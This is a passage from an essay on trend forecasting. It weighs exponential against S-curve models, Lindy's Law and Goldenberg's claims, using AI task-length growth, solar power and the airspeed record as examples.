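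### The case for including the bend

A LessWrong user argued the opposite when starting a discussion about whether all exponentials eventually become S-curves. The user complained that people keep publishing exponential charts that leave out the end of growth. Such charts, the user argued, are certain to be wrong in the long run, and readers who take them literally can make foolish decisions with their money. The user wanted modellers to say at least roughly where they expect growth to end, even if the range is wide.

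Critics replied that a model can be useful without covering everything. A physics student knows that a spring's pull stops being proportional to its stretch if someone pulls hard enough, but the rule still works for small stretches. An S-curve can have the right general shape and still give terrible predictions, for example if it puts the present at the halfway point when growth is really 1 per cent complete. One critic had bet $250 that the length of tasks AI can do would soon grow more slowly than an exponential. The critic listed specific reasons for the bet and stressed that fitting an S-curve was not one of them.

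These positions can be reconciled. An exponential is a sensible short-term forecast if the forecaster states how far ahead it is meant to apply. A forecaster can also honestly give a wide range for the ceiling, which stops readers from assuming that growth has no end. The evidence counts against fitting a single S-curve with a precise bend, because such a curve looks more informative than the data allow.

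For forecasters who know nothing about the process behind a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. AI's rapid growth began around 2019, so the default estimate is another seven years. In the simplest version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + x) chance of lasting at least x more years, so it has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

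The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape. If AI progress sped up a couple of years ago, as the recent doubling times suggest, the rule predicts that the current pace will last only about two more years. Sandberg and colleagues say a closely related principle can help estimate an inflection point, but they advise caution. The rule is reasonable when we don't know what might stop the growth, but it is a poor substitute for finding out.

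Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best guide. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic before its growth slows, using how fast the disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many are susceptible. An engineer might have worked out the top speed of a type of jet engine before anyone reached it.

The November reports suggest that AI may face a constraint of this kind. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If this is the constraint, models' judgement should keep lagging behind their coding until developers find a way round it. Researchers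 could test this prediction, but they could not have derived it from the shape of METR's curve.

### Which of Goldenberg's claims survive

The objection rules out using early data alone to predict when a curve will bend. Goldenberg's post gives no method for doing this, but anyone who applies its advice by judging a technology's position on the curve from its growth so far will tend to place the present near the middle, whether or not it is.

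Forecasts of what Goldenberg calls evolution curves, including the Wharton forecast, should be less reliable than forecasts of diffusion curves, because their maximum is less obvious. Household ownership, which follows a diffusion curve, has a known maximum, so a forecaster begins with some information about the ceiling, though a niche product may stop far short of it. Computer speed and the length of task an AI can do have no such obvious maximum. Even for adoption, one participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had used S-curves to model new technologies, said that the time it takes is often fairly easy to estimate but that its midpoint and maximum are much harder.

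The post's warning against mistaking an S-curve for an exponential is still true, but it is dangerous as a forecasting rule. The solar forecasters and the Wharton team knew that growth must slow down, and they would have done better to assume it would continue for a few more years. Goldenberg's warnings against writing technologies off too early are better supported by this evidence. Solar power is also the kind of example the reviewers wanted from the post, because experts forecast its growth repeatedly and anyone can now compare those forecasts with the result.

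Goldenberg's advice that a slowdown may come before another S-curve also survives, partly because it is hard to refute. In Alexander's example of the airspeed record, jets replaced propellers, and each new type of engine raised the record after the last had reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. An observer who expected another curve after each slowdown would have been right several times and then wrong for decades, but could still say today that the next curve is coming.
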